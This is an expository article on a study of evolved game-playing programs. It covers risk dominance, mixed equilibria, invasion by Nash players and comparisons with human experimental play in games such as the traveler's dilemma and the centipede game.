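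The same arithmetic explains the traveler's dilemma, in which an airline compensates two travelers for lost luggage. In the agents' version, each claims between 4 and 11 dollars. Both receive the lower claim, minus a penalty R for the higher claimant and plus a reward R for the lower claimant. Undercutting the other by a dollar is profitable whenever R is above 1, and the only pure equilibrium with R = 2 is for both to claim 4. Each player's total is 7R if both claim 4 and 28 − 7R if both claim 11. These totals are equal at R = 2, where half the agents claimed 4 and half claimed 11. All the agents claimed 11 when R was smaller and 4 when it was larger. People in experiments also claim more when R is small.

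### Which equilibrium, and how often

In games with at least one pure equilibrium, the two players' actions formed a pure equilibrium 86.2 per cent of the time. In games with exactly one, they did so 83.8 per cent of the time, well below the students' 98 per cent, although many of the agents' games were larger.

When a game has two actions per player and two strict equilibria, the evolved rule picks the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. This criterion is risk dominance, which Selten developed earlier with John Harsanyi. In the coordination game from the opening section, where A is efficient and B is safer, a player who deviates alone loses 1 when both were playing A and 2 when both were playing B. The products are 1 and 4, so the rule picks B. Rare mutations also lead to B in the model by Kandori, Mailath and Rob.

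The students' rule would pick A, which has the higher total payoff. Evolution could not select for or against this rule, because the programs received only differences in payoffs, from which they could not find the highest total. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé treat payoffs as utilities, whose scale is arbitrary, so they multiplied each player's payoffs by a separate random number before giving them to the programs. This scaling also makes any sum across players meaningless.

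Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Deep Learning Across Games*, also found risk dominance using a different kind of learning. They trained two neural networks to play random games against each other, adjusting each to reduce its regret, the amount by which its payoff fell short of a best reply. The networks picked the risk-dominant equilibrium in games with two actions per player. Unlike the evolved agents, they came close to a Nash equilibrium in all games. This fits their training target, since two players with zero regret are in equilibrium by definition, whereas the genetic algorithm rewarded only payoffs.

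### Mixed equilibria

Each agent normally settles on a single action, but a population can still play a mixed equilibrium if its members choose different actions. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a third of the agents chose each action, as in the equilibrium. The 2019 paper gives a less symmetrical example. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
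| Row plays A | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays B | 2, 1 | 0, 4 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses A 75 per cent of the time and the column player 50 per cent. Of the agents, 79 per cent chose A as row player and 49 per cent as column player.

A third example, Battle of the Sexes, is less convincing. Two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they go to different events, both get nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite 60 per cent of the time, and 59 per cent of the agents did so. The 2019 paper counted this as an almost exact match. The 2021 version calls it a coincidence, because the agents' figure stays at 59 per cent whatever the two payoffs are, while the equilibrium figure changes with them and would be 83 per cent for payoffs of 5 and 1.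 People's choices in experiments also stay around 60 to 65 per cent regardless of the payoffs, so the agents' figure predicts them better than the equilibrium does.

The percentages also combine 100 populations that never played one another. Within a single population, 98.8 per cent of agents chose the same action in an average game. Some of the apparent mixing may therefore come from whole populations settling on different actions.

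### Can Nash players invade?

Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé tested the evolved agents against hypothetical players who always choose the equilibrium action, in games with exactly one pure equilibrium. The table shows average payoffs.

| | Against evolved agents | Against Nash players |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved agent | 9.09 | 7.51 |
| Nash player | 7.76 | 8.69 |

Each type does best against its own kind, so neither can invade the other while rare. Under the replicator equation, a population of only these two types would converge to the evolved rule if that rule's starting share were above 47 per cent, and to Nash play if it were below. The evolved rule therefore takes over from a slightly wider range of starting shares, and it earns a higher payoff once established.

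A player who always knew the best reply to the rest of the population would be a more dangerous invader than Nash play. The evolved agents' actions were best replies only 83.8 per cent of the time, and such a player would earn 8 per cent more. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé add that this gain would become a loss of 7.8 per cent if the opponent then switched to a best reply. But an opponent in a one-round game cannot switch, so the loss could protect the residents only if other programs later evolved to counter the invader. Such an invader is hard to write in 32 instructions without knowing how the population plays each new game, and this difficulty keeps it out.

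Nash play can also win if the starting conditions change. In the main runs, the memory in which a reply program keeps its running score started at zero, which makes adding up losses easy. When Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé repeated the 100 runs with random numbers in that memory, 48 populations evolved the adding rule and 46 evolved agents that played the Nash equilibrium at least 99 per cent of the time in games with a single pure equilibrium. The remaining six seemed to contain both types.

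The reply programs of these Nash players multiplied the deviation losses and gave high scores only when no loss was negative. In ultimatum games over 50 or 100 dollars, these players offered 8 per cent. They earned less than the populations that added the losses, and less than half as much in games without a pure equilibrium. Their success fits the pattern in the table, where a rule that earns less can persist once it is common.

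### How far the result depends on the set-up

A weakness of adding up deviation losses is that irrelevant actions affect the total. All the agents defected in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé then gave them the symmetric game below, in which C is worse than both other actions whatever the opponent does. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
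|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| C | −2 | 0 | −3 |

Without C, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which B is cooperation. With C present, all the agents played B. If both play B, a player would lose 10 by switching to C and gain 1 by switching to A, a net loss of 9 across the two switches. If both play A, the corresponding loss is only 1 + 3 = 4. The agents therefore cooperate because C is available, even though nobody should ever play it. A new DefectBot would earn 11 from each of them.

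Selection does little to remove this mistake because the payoffs in the selection games are independent random numbers. Prisoner's Dilemmas with a useless third action are rare among such games, so an agent that plays them badly loses almost nothing over 1,000 games. A population that met them often would probably evolve a different rule. In *Transfer of conflict and cooperation from experienced games to new games*, Spiliopoulos (2015) similarly found that neural networks trained on games with stronger incentives to cooperate also cooperated more in unfamiliar games.

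Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé tested whether the adding rule evolved because of such useless actions. They removed every strictly dominated action before the agents saw a game and ran the evolution again. The adding rule won in 93 of 100 runs when memory started at zero and in 81 when it started with random numbers. Nash players won in none of the first set of runs and one of the second. The rule therefore usually wins even without dominated actions, but some of its answers change, since the agents in these runs could no longer cooperate in the game with C.

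The form of V also limits what can evolve. An agent judges each pair of actions by what a player could gain or lose by switching against one particular opposing action. This does not account for how much the agent's own payoff would vary if the opponent did something unexpected, a risk that people seem to care about, as Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé point out. The students' average rule cannot be written in this form either, because it depends on an action's payoffs against all the opponent's actions.

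Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé argue that a constant flow of random programs makes their result stochastically stable, because any surviving rule must cope with irrational opponents and resist newcomers. At first the computer altered about 160 of the 200 program copies made in each cycle, but this flow fell to about two altered copies per cycle for the last 20,000 cycles. Payoffs and behaviour showed no trend over that period, which is good evidence that the populations had stopped changing but weaker evidence for stochastic stability, which concerns the very long run. The runs with random memory ended in two very different states under identical rules, which suggests that 100,000 cycles were too few to erase the effects of early chance events.

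The programs also lose no payoff for the instructions they contain or the time they take. In Mengel's *Learning across games* (2012), players group games into categories, and reasoning with finer categories reduces their payoffs more. Learning across games can then destabilise even strict Nash equilibria, however small the reduction.

### Comparison with human play

Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé compared their agents with theory or experiments in 11 well-known games, none of which they had used for selection. The agents resembled people in the ultimatum game and the traveler's dilemma, and also in a game where two players can give each other part of their income. Giving nothing is always better for the giver, yet the agents gave 1 dollar, and people in an experiment gave averages of 0.99 and 1.03 dollars. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let a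 pot of money grow, and the only equilibrium outcome is to stop at once. Only 22 per cent of pairs of agents did so, while 52 per cent stopped one move before the end. People also tend to continue for several moves, though seldom to the end.

These matches are impressive for a rule that evolved on random numbers, but they depend on the choice of games. The rule's answer depends on how many actions a game lists, and an experimenter could describe the same situation with more or fewer actions. The Nash players that evolved from random memory matched people much less well, so selection did not inevitably produce human-like play.

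Evolved agents and people can make similar choices without reasoning in similar ways. In games with two actions per player, a representative evolved agent always plays a best reply to its guess about the opponent's action, even when the guess is wrong. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) asked people to state their values and beliefs before choosing an action in games with three actions per player. Only just over half of the choices were consistent with those statements.
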